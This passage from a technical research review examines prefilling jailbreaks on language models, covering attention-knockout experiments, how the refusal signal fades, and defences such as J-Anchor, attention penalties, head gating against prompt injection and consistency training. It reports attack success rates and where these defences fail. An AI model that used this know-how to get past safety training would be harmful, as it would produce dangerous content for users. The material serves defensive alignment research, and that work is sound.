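$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Kwon added $\ln(1-\lambda)$ to the score wherever $j$ was a prefill token and $i$ was one of the first nine generated tokens. This multiplies $e^{s_{ij}}$ by $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ the link disappears, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it has half its strength before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The knockout covered all layers and all attention heads, the parallel units that each calculate their own weights.

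The prefill received only about 8% of the attention on average. Removing that attention entirely redistributes it to the other tokens in proportion to their existing shares, so each share grows by about 9%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the prefill's share drops from 8% to about 4.2%.

Removing any 8% of a token's attention might disrupt the reply, so the experiment needed a control. Removing the same number of tokens at random would not be a fair comparison, because some tokens at the start of a conversation attract far more attention than others regardless of their content. For each request, Kwon therefore picked as many tokens outside the prefill as there were in it, with combined attention that matched the prefill's. The match averaged 98%. Kwon wrote down the hypothesis, and what would count against it, before running the test.

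These are the results for 100 harmful requests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, all with the prefill in place:

| Links removed | Refusals | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| Early reply to prefill | 24% | 18% |
| Whole reply to prefill | 29% | 3% |
| Late reply to prefill | 4% | 53% |
| Early reply to prefill, at half strength | 3% | 49% |
| Early reply to other tokens, equal attention | 1% | 50% |

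Attention to the prefill helps keep a harmful reply going. Removing the early links raised refusals by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 30), while removing the same amount of attention elsewhere had no such effect. On 24 harmless requests with the same prefill, refusals rose only from zero to one (4%), which is reassuring but thin evidence given the small sample.

Halving the links to the prefill changed nothing, so the effect seems to have a threshold. If that holds more widely, a training penalty on attention would have to remove most of those links to make much difference. The experiment also found no effect late in the reply, but "late" here means the second half of a very short window, so we can infer little from it about the hundredth or thousandth token of a long answer.

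Most of the replies that stopped being harmful did not become refusals. Removing all the links almost eliminated harmful content, but the model refused only 29% of the time, so about two thirds of replies were neither harmful nor refusals. By Kwon's measure of word variety, these replies were not stuck in repetition, but the measure does not distinguish sensible replies from pointless ones. This hardly matters to someone who only wants the harmful answer gone, but it means the model has not returned to how it behaves without a prefill.

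Both measures are crude. Kwon counted refusals by matching replies against a fixed list of phrases, which misses refusals worded in other ways, and used an automatic rule to detect harmful step-by-step content. In a sample of 50 attacked replies, 48 were not refusals. The rule flagged 36 of those 48, while a manual reading found 45 harmful, so the true rates of harmful content are probably higher than those in the table. But the two measures consistently moved in opposite directions, so a quirk of the phrase list is unlikely to explain the result.

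The knockout also can't affect the first generated token, because the model predicts it from the last position of the prefill, before there are any generated tokens whose links can be removed. So the experiment tests whether attention keeps a harmful reply going, not whether it starts one. Later tokens can also still attend to the first generated token. If that token commits the reply to an answer, the model may continue from it alone, which could be one reason the model still failed to refuse in about three quarters of cases.

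Phi-3-mini showed nearly the same pattern. Removing the early links raised refusals from 1% to 25%, against 1% in the control, and neither late removal nor half-strength links had any effect. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B resisted the prefill better to begin with, refusing 24% of the time, and removing the early links left refusals at 20%. But harmful content fell from 16% to 0%, compared with 23% in the control. In that model, attention to the prefill supported the harmful answer, but removing that attention did not increase refusals.

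A larger model may also depend less on the opening of its reply than one with 1.5 billion parameters, if it can recognise a prefill and return to its usual answer. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions of taste, such as whether they preferred independent or big-budget games, and prefilled answers that went against their usual preference. When asked afterwards whether someone had inserted text into its replies, Claude Opus 4.5 spotted between 9% and 35% of these prefills and never flagged its own words. It also often returned to its usual answer without mentioning the prefill.

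### Ordinary text continuation

Two explanations fit the results so far. The prefill might suppress a refusal that the model would otherwise produce, in which case the attention links carry the suppression and cutting them allows the model to refuse. Or the model might just continue the prefill as it would any other text.

Kwon separated these by repeating the knockout on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no trained refusal to suppress. Removing the early links cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, harmful content fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control. Since the dependence on the prefill appears without safety training, Kwon reads it as ordinary text continuation. On this view, safety training only affects what the model does when it can no longer follow the prefill. The trained model sometimes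 refuses, and the base model produces something less useful.

This is the best reading of the evidence, though safety training may also have a smaller effect. Kwon measured where the probability went when the knockout made the compliant continuation less likely. In the safety-trained model, about 24% of the lost probability moved to words that open a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model. Safety training therefore makes the model somewhat more inclined to refuse, but the measurement doesn't show whether the prefill had been suppressing that tendency or the model had nothing better to continue.

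Kwon looked for the source of this pull in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after attention has gathered information. Passing only the effect of the knockout through those layers lowered the probability of compliance by 21 percentage points in the trained model and 25 in the base model, but barely raised the probability of a refusal in either. So the feed-forward layers also help to continue the text, and the extra pull must come from elsewhere.

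Independent measurements on Llama models are consistent with this. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) used the requests and replies from Qi and colleagues' recovery training to measure how much probability the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. The probability rose steeply over the first few tokens and then levelled off at a much higher value, for both refusals and harmful replies. The base models therefore showed no preference for safety here, and gave higher probability to the next tokens of either kind of reply once it had begun.

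Lyu and colleagues argue that alignment is shallow because training changes a model little where it already predicts the right token with high confidence. If $p$ is the probability of the right token, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is $p - 1$, so the gradient for a token at 0.99 is about a ninetieth the size of the gradient for one at 0.1. The base model can mostly finish a refusal once it has started, so nearly all the learning happens on the opening words. Their proof assumes near-certain predictions, but the measured probabilities are closer to 0.5, so the effect is weaker in practice than the theorem suggests. The argument still fits the success of recovery examples, because a refusal is very unlikely in the middle of a harmful reply and its first words there produce a large gradient.

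They also found that inserting a short harmful passage into a refusal could make the rest of the reply harmful, even after many tokens of refusing. So existing text can strongly influence what follows later in a reply as well as at the start. The effect is strong near the start in Kwon's experiments partly because the prefill was there.

Openings affect replies in much the same way when safety isn't involved. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied why reasoning models think for much longer after some first words than after others. They changed only the first word of an existing chain of thought and kept the next 199 tokens unchanged. On a set of school mathematics problems, replacing a word such as "Okay" with "First" cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's remaining reasoning from an average of 1,461 tokens to 525. Since the text in between was the same, the first word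 must have kept influencing the model directly.

They then blocked attention to the first word at the positions where it most affected the next prediction. Across three models and two sets of problems, this closed between 51% and 96% of the gap in length, even though it changed fewer than a quarter of the positions. Blocking attention at every third position closed less of the gap. The sensitive positions were most common early on but also occurred later, which is another reason not to assume that attention to a prefill stops mattering after nine tokens.

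If the prefill works through the same mechanism that keeps any text coherent, a defence that weakens this mechanism in all contexts is likely to harm ordinary replies too. For example, a model needs to attend to the beginning of its own answer to finish a list or keep to a format.

### How the refusal signal fades

The activations at the request stay fixed, but those at later positions change, and these later activations determine what the model writes next. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked them token by token with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation in a middle layer will affect the words a model goes on to produce. One score measured how far each activation leaned towards refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and another measured how far it leaned towards words like "illegal" and "dangerous". Both scores are in standard deviations from the average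 for harmless conversations.

The table gives average scores for 572 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, all with the same short prefill:

| Signal | Outcome of the attack | Start of prefill | End of prefill | During the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal | Failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness | Succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness | Failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

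In successful attacks, the refusal signal fell by 0.85 over the prefill and the harmfulness signal by only 0.25. By the time the model was writing its reply, hardly any sign of refusal remained, but the harm was still detectable. Some of this is close to true by definition, since a reply that refuses will lean towards words like "sorry". The scores at the end of the prefill are more informative because the model has not yet written anything, and the refusal signal was also much weaker there in attacks that went on to succeed than in those that failed. It was already weaker at the start, so the requests explain part of the difference.

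The finding also depends on where the measurement starts. Both signals are much stronger at the marker that opens the model's turn, just before the prefill. From there to the end of the prefill, they fell by almost the same amount in failed attacks, 1.89 for refusal and 1.81 for harmfulness. Much of the drop in both comes at the first prefilled token, after which the refusal signal fades faster.

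Treating the two signals separately is reasonable, since Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, also found that harmfulness and refusal are distinct inside the model, both at the request and in the reply. But when attacks succeeded by rewriting the request, they saw a strong refusal signal during the reply that came too late to change it. A fading refusal signal may therefore be typical of prefilling rather than of successful attacks in general.

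The signal can also come back if the marker for the model's turn is inserted again partway through a harmful reply. Zhang and colleagues found that this often makes the model refuse, even after hundreds of harmful tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time with a 100-token prefill, but more than 95% of the time with the marker inserted, even after 500 tokens. A simple classifier using the activations at the inserted marker distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy, but it did much worse using those at the last token of the reply. The model still has the information it needs to refuse, but makes little use of it while continuing a text.

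Yang and colleagues used their measurements to build J-Anchor, a defence that restores the fading refusal signal while the model runs, without changing its weights. It measures the refusal score $z_R$ and the harmfulness score $z_H$ at the marker before the prefill. If they are high enough to suggest a harmful request, it sets a target of $\rho \max(z_R, z_H)$ for the refusal signal, where $\rho$ is 2 or 3 depending on the model. Whenever the signal drops too low during the prefill or the reply, J-Anchor adds just enough along the refusal directions to bring it back to the target. On Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, J-Anchor reduced the success rate of a short prefill from 54–89% to at most 3.8%, measured with a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, with little increase in over-refusal.

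They also compared it with recovery training and circuit breakers, using 500-token prefills. These are the attack success rates on StrongREJECT:

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Recovery training | 60.1% | 6.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| J-Anchor | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Recovery training cut the success rate of short prefills to 1% or less on both models but failed against 500-token prefills on Llama, another case of protection fading with length. With J-Anchor, long prefills still succeeded 11.5% of the time on Qwen3-8B.

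The direction of the correction usually matters. With random directions, 34% to 50% of short-prefill attacks still succeeded on three of the four models. On Gemma 4, random directions worked almost as well as the refusal directions, and 0.3% of these attacks succeeded. As in Kwon's experiments, a disturbance can sometimes stop a harmful continuation without restoring anything specific to refusal.

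On Qwen3.5-4B with long prefills, correcting the signal only during the prefill left an attack success rate of 18.2%, while correcting it only during the reply left 4.8%. Kwon, by contrast, found that the harm direction did almost nothing unless it was also present at the prefill's positions. J-Anchor makes a stronger correction along several directions and keeps checking throughout the reply, which may be why it can recover after the prefill.

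J-Anchor depends on recognising the request as harmful at the outset. When Yang and colleagues combined long prefills with attacks spread over several turns, the defence switched on in 84 of 100 conversations, and one of those ended in a harmful reply. It never switched on in the other 16, of which 13 ended in a harmful reply. Anyone who downloads the weights can also run the model without J-Anchor.

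## Training a model to attend less to a harmful prefill

J-Anchor and attention knockout both act while the model runs. Attention regularisation is meant to build a similar effect into the weights by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows with how much reply tokens attend to a harmful prefill. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* proposed such a penalty. The description below is based on the general definition and does not assess that paper's measurements.

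### The penalty and its gradient

Take a recovery example with a request $x$, a harmful opening $h_{\le k}$ as the prefill, and a refusal $r$. In one attention head, let $w_j$ be the attention weight that a reply token gives to token $j$. If $P$ is the set of prefill tokens, the attention mass on the prefill is

$$M = \sum_{j \in P} w_j$$

A generic form of the training loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}) + \gamma \, \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} M_c$$

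Here $C$ is the chosen set of combinations of layer, head and reply position, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term, the ordinary loss for a recovery example, is still needed because a low $M$ does not determine what the model should write instead. When the knockout in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* removed all the links to the prefill, most replies were neither harmful nor refusals.

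Training can change the attention weights only through the scores $s_j$ from which the model computes them. Raising one score raises that token's weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial s_m} = w_j(\mathbf{1}[j=m] - w_m)$$

The bracketed indicator is 1 when $j$ and $m$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Adding this up over the prefill tokens gives

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_m} = \begin{cases} w_m(1-M) & \text{if } m \text{ is a prefill token} \\ -w_m M & \text{if it is any other token} \end{cases}$$

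Training moves each score against its gradient, so it lowers the scores of prefill tokens and raises the rest. For example, if $M = 0.6$, a prefill token with a weight of 0.2 has a gradient of 0.08, and a request token with a weight of 0.1 has a gradient of −0.06.

The gradients of all the prefill tokens add up to $M(1-M)$, which is 0.24 in this example. This total is largest at $M = 0.5$ and approaches zero as $M$ nears 0 or 1. The penalty therefore has little effect on a head that attends almost entirely to the prefill, and it also weakens as it pushes $M$ towards 0. Penalising $\log M$ would make the total approach 1 as $M$ falls, and penalising $-\log(1-M)$ would act most strongly on the heads with the highest $M$.

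The size of the reduction matters too. With $M = 0.6$, halving every link to the prefill leaves 0.3 on the prefill and 0.4 elsewhere, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$ on the prefill. Keeping a tenth of each link gives 0.13, and removing the links gives 0. Halving the links requires lowering each prefill token's score by about 0.7, and keeping a tenth requires lowering it by 2.3. Removing them would require an infinitely low score, so training can approach the knockout but not reach it. Since halving the links had no effect in the knockout experiment, a penalty that only halves them may also do little, although a model in training can adapt in ways that a frozen one can't.

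### Which positions to penalise

This and the following points about the penalty's design are analysis, not measurement. They follow from the definition and from experiments on other methods.

The attention penalty has to apply to tokens after the request, because the prefill can't affect attention within the request. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) notes that a loss comparing attention within the request with and without a prefill therefore has nothing to correct.

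Like the knockout, a penalty on reply tokens does not cover the first generated word, because the model predicts that word from the last prefill position. Extending $C$ to this position would limit what the model gathers from the rest of the prefill, but it could not exclude the last token, which is also part of the harmful text. In the generic loss, only the refusal term trains the first word. J-Anchor has an advantage here because Yang and colleagues designed it to correct the activations at every prefill position, including the last.

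The training examples also differ from a successful attack, in which more harmful tokens follow the prefill. In a recovery example, a refusal follows the prefill, so the model learns to attend less to the prefill once it is already refusing. The same kind of gap makes ordinary refusal training shallow. One remedy would be to run the model on the whole harmful reply and penalise attention from its later tokens to its first $k$, while leaving those later tokens out of the next-word loss so that the model doesn't learn to write them.

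The knockout worked only early in the reply, but penalising only the first few reply positions would be risky, because the penalty would do nothing to stop an attack that got past them.

### Which layers and heads to penalise

The knockout removed the links in every layer and head, which is simple but may be a poor guide for training. The best evidence comes from a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in outside text the model reads, such as a web page or email. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) label each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. They then train gates that reduce each head's attention to each kind of token by a learned amount, which takes only 18,432 trained numbers for GPT-OSS-20B, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Each gate adds a number to the attention score, as the knockout does.

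They compared these gates with a single reduction for all heads on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, in which a model must complete tasks with software tools while under attack. The first column gives the percentage of each link's strength that remains before rescaling, relative to links to trusted text.

| Attention to untrusted text | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
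|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% in every head | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| 9% in every head | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| 4% in every head | 22.6% | under 0.4% | 2.7% | under 0.4% |
| Learned for each head | 59.6% | 1.1% | 50.2% | 8.9% |

A uniform reduction strong enough to stop nearly all the attacks also stopped the model from doing most of its work. The generic loss, which averages $M$ over all heads, is less rigid because training can lower $M$ more in some heads than in others. But the penalty still pushes $M$ down in every head, and only the other training examples train the model to keep attention where it is useful.

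Some heads may need to attend more to the harmful text. A minority of the gates learned to increase relative attention to untrusted tokens, and Shilov and colleagues suspected that these heads help the model notice an attack. In a test where GPT-OSS-20B summarised emails and was supposed to flag hidden instructions, it flagged 11.0% of them without any gates, 28.2% with only the attention-increasing gates active, and 3.1% with all the gates active, although the full set did make the model less likely to follow the instructions.

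A penalty on attention to prefills could have the same side effect. The model can detect an openly harmful request from the request alone, but if the request is disguised and the harm shows only in the reply, the model needs to attend to the reply to detect the harm and stop. Recovery training already does little against some disguised requests, and an attention penalty could make that weakness worse.

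It is also hard to know in advance which layers to choose. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, the gates changed attention most in layers 15 to 40 and 70 to 80, while in GPT-OSS-20B the changes were spread more evenly. Some newer models also use linear attention in some of their layers. Linear attention compresses earlier text into a running summary and computes no separate weight for each token, so $M$ does not exist in those layers. Qwen3.5-4B, one of the models on which Yang and colleagues tested J-Anchor, is one such model. A penalty could cover only its ordinary attention layers, and the prefill could still influence the reply through the others.

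### A low attention mass can hide a strong influence

Even in an ordinary model, information from the prefill can reach a reply token indirectly. Attention in a lower layer might carry it to the second word of the reply, and attention in a higher layer might then carry it from the second word to the third, whose $M$ could be zero in every layer. Penalising $M$ at every layer and reply position would block most such routes, but not the one through the first generated word.

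Attention weights also measure only part of a token's influence. A head's output is $\sum_j w_j v_j$, where $w_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and the vector $v_j$ holds the information that token passes on. If training cuts a prefill token's weight from 0.2 to 0.02 while its vector grows tenfold, the penalty falls but the token contributes as much as before. Penalising the size of $w_j v_j$ would make this shortcut harder. A developer could also run a knockout on the trained model, removing the few remaining attention links to the prefill. If this changes the reply a lot, the prefill still has a strong influence through those links.

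### Where the displaced attention goes

The generic penalty moves attention away from the prefill without directing it to the request. The gradient for a token outside the prefill is $-w_m M$, so the tokens that already have the most attention gain the most. These are often attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, such as the first token of the conversation.

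In the earlier example with $M = 0.6$, suppose that a sink has 0.3 of the attention and the request has 0.1. The sink's score then gets three times as strong a push as the request's. If the prefill links disappeared and the rest kept their proportions, the sink would have 0.75 of the attention and the request 0.25, so the head would mostly attend to a token that has no bearing on whether to refuse. Adding a reward for attention to the request would directly address this, though it might also encourage the model to ignore its own earlier words.

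In GPT-OSS, each head instead has a built-in sink that is not a token, and any attention it receives contributes nothing to the head's output. Moving attention from the prefill to this sink makes the head's output smaller without adding information from the request. Shilov and colleagues gave the sink its own gate partly because changing the scores of all the tokens but not the sink would change how much the head contributes overall.

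One published method does put a penalty on attention weights into the training loss, but it targets sinks and a different attack. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, wanted to protect a company that fine-tunes a model on customers' data when some of that data is harmful. For each head, they measure the average attention that other tokens pay to the sink, once on harmful answers and once on refusals. If $d_n$ is the first average minus the second for head $n$, and there are $N$ heads, the loss is

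$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \gamma \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_n \max(0, d_n)$$

The penalty is zero for any head that attends to the sink no more on harmful answers than on refusals. The researchers fine-tuned models on 100 harmful examples and 900 school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave unsafe answers to new harmful requests and how often they solved the mathematics problems.

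| Penalty strength $\gamma$ | Llama3-8B: unsafe answers | Llama3-8B: problems solved | Qwen2.5-14B: unsafe answers | Qwen2.5-14B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 64.7% | 27.3% | 90.7% |
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 67.4% | 24.5% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 68.1% | 17.5% | 90.4% |
| 300 | 8.9% | 68.5% | 11.3% | 90.8% |
| 500 | 8.4% | 68.4% | 22.2% | 86.7% |

A term in the loss can change a model's attention patterns, and more than 96% of the attention heads moved in the intended direction. The term added about three minutes to an 11-minute training run and increased memory use by 5%. Its best strength depends on the model. On Qwen, raising the strength from 300 to 500 doubled the rate of unsafe answers and reduced accuracy.

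Why the method works is less clear. Liu and colleagues say that the heads with a positive $d_n$ contribute to harmful behaviour, but they are inconsistent about whether harm rose or fell when they switched those heads off. Their main experiments did not include prefilling attacks. The method penalises attention to a sink, which is usually the first token, so we can infer little from its success about what would happen if a model attended less to the start of its own reply.

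### Harmless prefills

A defended model should still follow the harmless prefills that developers use. If the training data contain prefills only on harmful requests, the model could lower $M$ by attending less to the start of any reply. The obvious safeguard is to add harmless requests with prefilled openings and train the model to continue them normally, without the penalty. The model can then do well on both kinds of example only if its attention depends on whether the content is harmful.

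Attention regularisation gives the model a harder task than the gates in *Heads of Security* have. Those gates receive a label for every token, both in training and in use. Attention regularisation uses labels for the prefill tokens during training, but the finished model gets none. It has to infer from the text alone when to attend less to the opening of its reply, and a prefill occupies the same position as words the model wrote itself. If the model distinguishes the two imperfectly, answers to people who don't use prefills will also suffer, because any long answer depends on its own beginning.

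Labels would make the task easier for a hosted service, which knows which tokens the customer supplied. Shilov and colleagues treat the model's own output as trusted and did not test prefills, but a provider could label the prefilled part of a reply as untrusted and train gates for that case. Their gates cut the success rate of the strongest automated prompt injections on GPT-OSS-20B from 97% to 10%, so the idea seems worth trying. It would not protect open-weight models, because anyone running one could label the prefill as trusted.

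### Spreading safety over more heads

Other training methods target attention heads without singling out the prefill. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, argue that refusal depends on too few heads. They scored each head by how strongly its output at the end of a harmful request points along the refusal direction. Switching off the 50 highest-scoring of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads made the model answer a request it had refused.

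Their remedy, attention head-level dropout, switches off each head at random with probability 0.5 while the model trains on its replies to harmful requests. The outputs of the remaining heads are doubled to keep the total about the same. Since any head may be off, the model can't rely on a few of them to refuse. All heads stay on for harmless requests. The method uses the 256 harmful requests and the weight of 0.2 on safety data from Qi and colleagues' recovery training, but not the harmful openings.

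After this training, switching off heads raised the rate of harmful answers much more slowly. The models also resisted attacks that rewrite the request:

| Attack | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Qwen2-7B before | Qwen2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (stronger version) | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 21% |
| Optimised suffix | 74% | 0% | 75% | 8% |
| Adaptive random search | 100% | 0% | 100% | 4% |

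These gains are large, but they are measured against the original models. Without a model trained on the same data with every head left on, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from dropout and how much from extra training on refusals.

Huang and colleagues did not report a test on prefills. There is little reason to expect reliable protection, because their training only teaches the model to refuse from the first word. Fail-closed alignment also spreads refusal out, and it left Llama3-8B very vulnerable to prefills. Dropout needs no change to the data format, so it would be easy to combine with recovery examples. Testing the combination would show whether spreading refusal over more heads helps once the model has also learned to refuse in the middle of a reply.

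### Learning how strongly each head should act

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, leave the model's weights alone and train a small controller that makes some heads' outputs stronger and others weaker. For a selected head, the output at each token is multiplied by

$$\exp\!\left[\ln 5 \cdot \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tilde{q}^\top u}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

Here $\tilde{q}$ is the head's query at that token, scaled to a standard size. The query is the vector from which the head computes its attention scores, and $d$ is its length. Training sets the vector $u$ and the number $b$. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the factor lies between 0.2 and 5. The method learns the factors and which heads to select at the same time, and by default it selects 20% of the heads.

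Training on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples raised five models' average refusal rate on attacks from 71.2% to 96.6%. Scaling only selected heads again worked better than scaling every head, which gave 92.3%. Replacing the query-dependent scaling factors with fixed ones reduced the average more, to 82.9%. When attackers optimised their prompts against the defended models, the models refused 85.2% of attacks on average, compared with 59.2% for undefended models under the same kinds of attack.

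None of the nine attack types was a prefill, and Obidov and colleagues assume that the attacker can act only through the prompt. The controller works only while the model processes the input, but it can still affect the reply because the generated tokens attend to the altered request. In effect, AttentionSwitch strengthens the signal from the request rather than weakening the signal from the prefill, as an attention penalty does.

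Whether this would stop a prefilling attack may depend on whether the controller stays on during the prefill, which most systems process together with the request, before the model generates anything. If it stays on, it can alter the last prefill position and therefore the first generated word, which a penalty on reply tokens can't do. If it switches off at the end of the request, it doesn't affect how the model processes the harmful opening. Training took about a minute on average with 30 examples, so both versions would be quick to test.

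## Output training and attention training compared on the same data

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* comes closest to a direct comparison between training a model's outputs and training its attention. Its prefill experiment used the same two models and the same harmful prefills to test a loss on predictions and a loss on attention patterns. The loss on predictions removed the measured effect of the attack, while the loss on attention patterns had almost no effect. In *two more methods for consistency training and some new ways*, an informal summary of the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues call output training the only viable approach of those they tried. But their attention loss differs from the penalty on attention to a harmful prefill, and it failed for a reason that doesn't apply to that penalty.

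### Consistency training

Both losses are forms of consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way on two versions of an input that differ only in something the model should ignore. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) used it against requests rewritten to get past refusal and against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For sycophancy, the clean version might be a multiple-choice question, and the altered version the same question with a remark that the user likes answer B. The training target is the model's own behaviour on the clean version, so nobody has to write a correct reply.

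In output matching, the model first answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then raises the probability of that answer $y$ after the altered prompt $x$. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), Imran, Gupta and colleagues write the loss as $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, summed over the altered prompts. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on an answer the model wrote itself. Activation matching penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the two prompts, at the tokens they share. Attention matching, which Gautam and colleagues introduced, does the same for attention weights.

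In an earlier study by Irpan and colleagues, output matching made Gemini 2.5 Flash more resistant to jailbreaks than activation matching did. Rewritten harmful requests succeeded 5.7% of the time after output matching and 38.1% after activation matching, averaged over two benchmarks. The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy.

Any such method also reproduces flaws in the behaviour it copies. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only requests that the model refused in their clean form. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

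### Matching predictions along the prefill

For a prefilling attack, the clean version is the request followed by the marker that opens the model's turn, and the altered version adds the prefill. Gautam and colleagues used an abliterated Gemma-3-12B to write 23 prefills for each of the 179 requests in ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests. The prefills follow the types in the survey by Struppek and colleagues. Gautam's team then trained low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B. With the adapter switched off, the original model supplies the training target.

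Let $p_0$ be the original model's distribution over the first word of its reply when there is no prefill. Let $q_t$ be the trained model's distribution over the next token after the first $t$ tokens of a prefill of length $k$. With $D$ for the KL divergence, the output loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} D(p_0, q_t) + 0.1\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

The same target applies at every point along the prefill. If the original model would almost certainly begin its response with "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), the loss pushes the trained model towards "I" after one prefilled token, after two, and so on. A ten-token prefill therefore gives ten training signals in a single pass, whereas a recovery example has only one cut-off point.

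This is close to recovery training, but it covers only the first word of the refusal, "I". The rest depends on the model's tendency to finish a refusal it has begun and on the small second term, the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a public collection of refusals. Gautam and colleagues added that term to stop the model from drifting into compliance everywhere.

The sum's endpoints are slightly odd. At $t=0$ the model has seen no prefill, so the term starts at zero and only discourages changes to the usual first word. The sum also stops one step before the end of the prefill, so it omits the position where the model starts writing in an attack. The omission probably matters little, since the end of one prefill looks much like the middle of a longer one.

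J-Anchor takes its reference from almost the same place, just before the prefill. Yang and colleagues also tried a single fixed target for all requests. On Qwen3.5-4B, attacks still almost always failed, but the refusal rate for harmless requests on one benchmark rose from 6.4% to 42.0%. This is some evidence for deriving the target from each request, as output matching does.

### Matching attention patterns

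Let $A_t$ be the attention weights that one head gives to earlier tokens when it processes token $t$ of the clean version, and $\tilde{A}_t$ the weights for the same token in the altered version. Attention matching penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, averaged over layers, heads and the tokens that both versions contain:

$$\text{JSD}(A_t, \tilde{A}_t) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(A_t, B_t) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(\tilde{A}_t, B_t), \qquad B_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_t + \tilde{A}_t)$$

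Suppose a head splits its attention 80:20 between a question and everything else, and a user's remark shifts the split to 40:60. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two patterns is then about 0.086. It ranges from zero for identical patterns to a maximum of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. It stays finite even when one pattern gives zero weight to a token that the other attends to, whereas the KL divergence can become infinite. Gautam and colleagues tried seven losses and found that training was smoothest with this kind.

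The method worked well on one held-out test. Averaged over five models, it reduced the effect of a user's wrong suggestion to 1.9% of its original size, compared with 78% for output matching. Its failure on prefills therefore needs a specific explanation.

### Why the attention loss is zero here

The request's tokens can't attend to a prefill that comes after them, so their activations are the same with and without it, and so are their attention weights. For every token $t$ of the request, in every layer and head,

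$$\tilde{A}_t = A_t, \quad \text{so} \quad \text{JSD}(A_t, \tilde{A}_t) = 0$$

Against prefills, the attention-matching loss is already at its minimum before training starts, so its gradient is zero and it does not change the adapter. If something else changed the adapter, the loss would pull attention within the request back towards the original pattern. The same holds for activation matching and for a fourth method, which matches activity in the feed-forward layers.

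Comparing activations only on the tokens after the inserted text does not help either. Irpan and colleagues did this and noted that it weakens the method against jailbreaks that add text at the end of a prompt. A prefill is the extreme case, because no tokens follow it when the attack begins.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found that position has a similar effect in sycophancy. Gupta also worked on the prefill study, so the two are not fully independent. They trained two small models with a hint before each question, and about four in five hints pointed to a wrong answer. When a wrong hint also came before the question in testing, every method removed at least 80% of its effect. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, where no question token could attend to it, attention and activation matching removed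 less than a tenth of its effect.

Output matching was also less effective when the hint came at the end, and on Llama it made the results worse. When the researchers varied the hint's position during training, output matching worked with the hint at the end on both models. Better data can evidently fix output matching, but by the masking argument it can't fix a loss computed over tokens that can't attend to the hint.

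### What the prefill test found

The test measured the extra compliance that a prefill causes:

$$\text{prefill attack rate} = P(\text{comply} \mid \text{request and prefill}) - P(\text{comply} \mid \text{request})$$

The test used 50 pairs from AdvBench, each with a harmful request and a prefill. The training requests came from a different collection. GPT-4o-mini judged each reply as a refusal or compliance. The score is the compliance rate under attack minus the rate without it, so a model that complies with 60% of requests under attack and 8% without it would score 52%.

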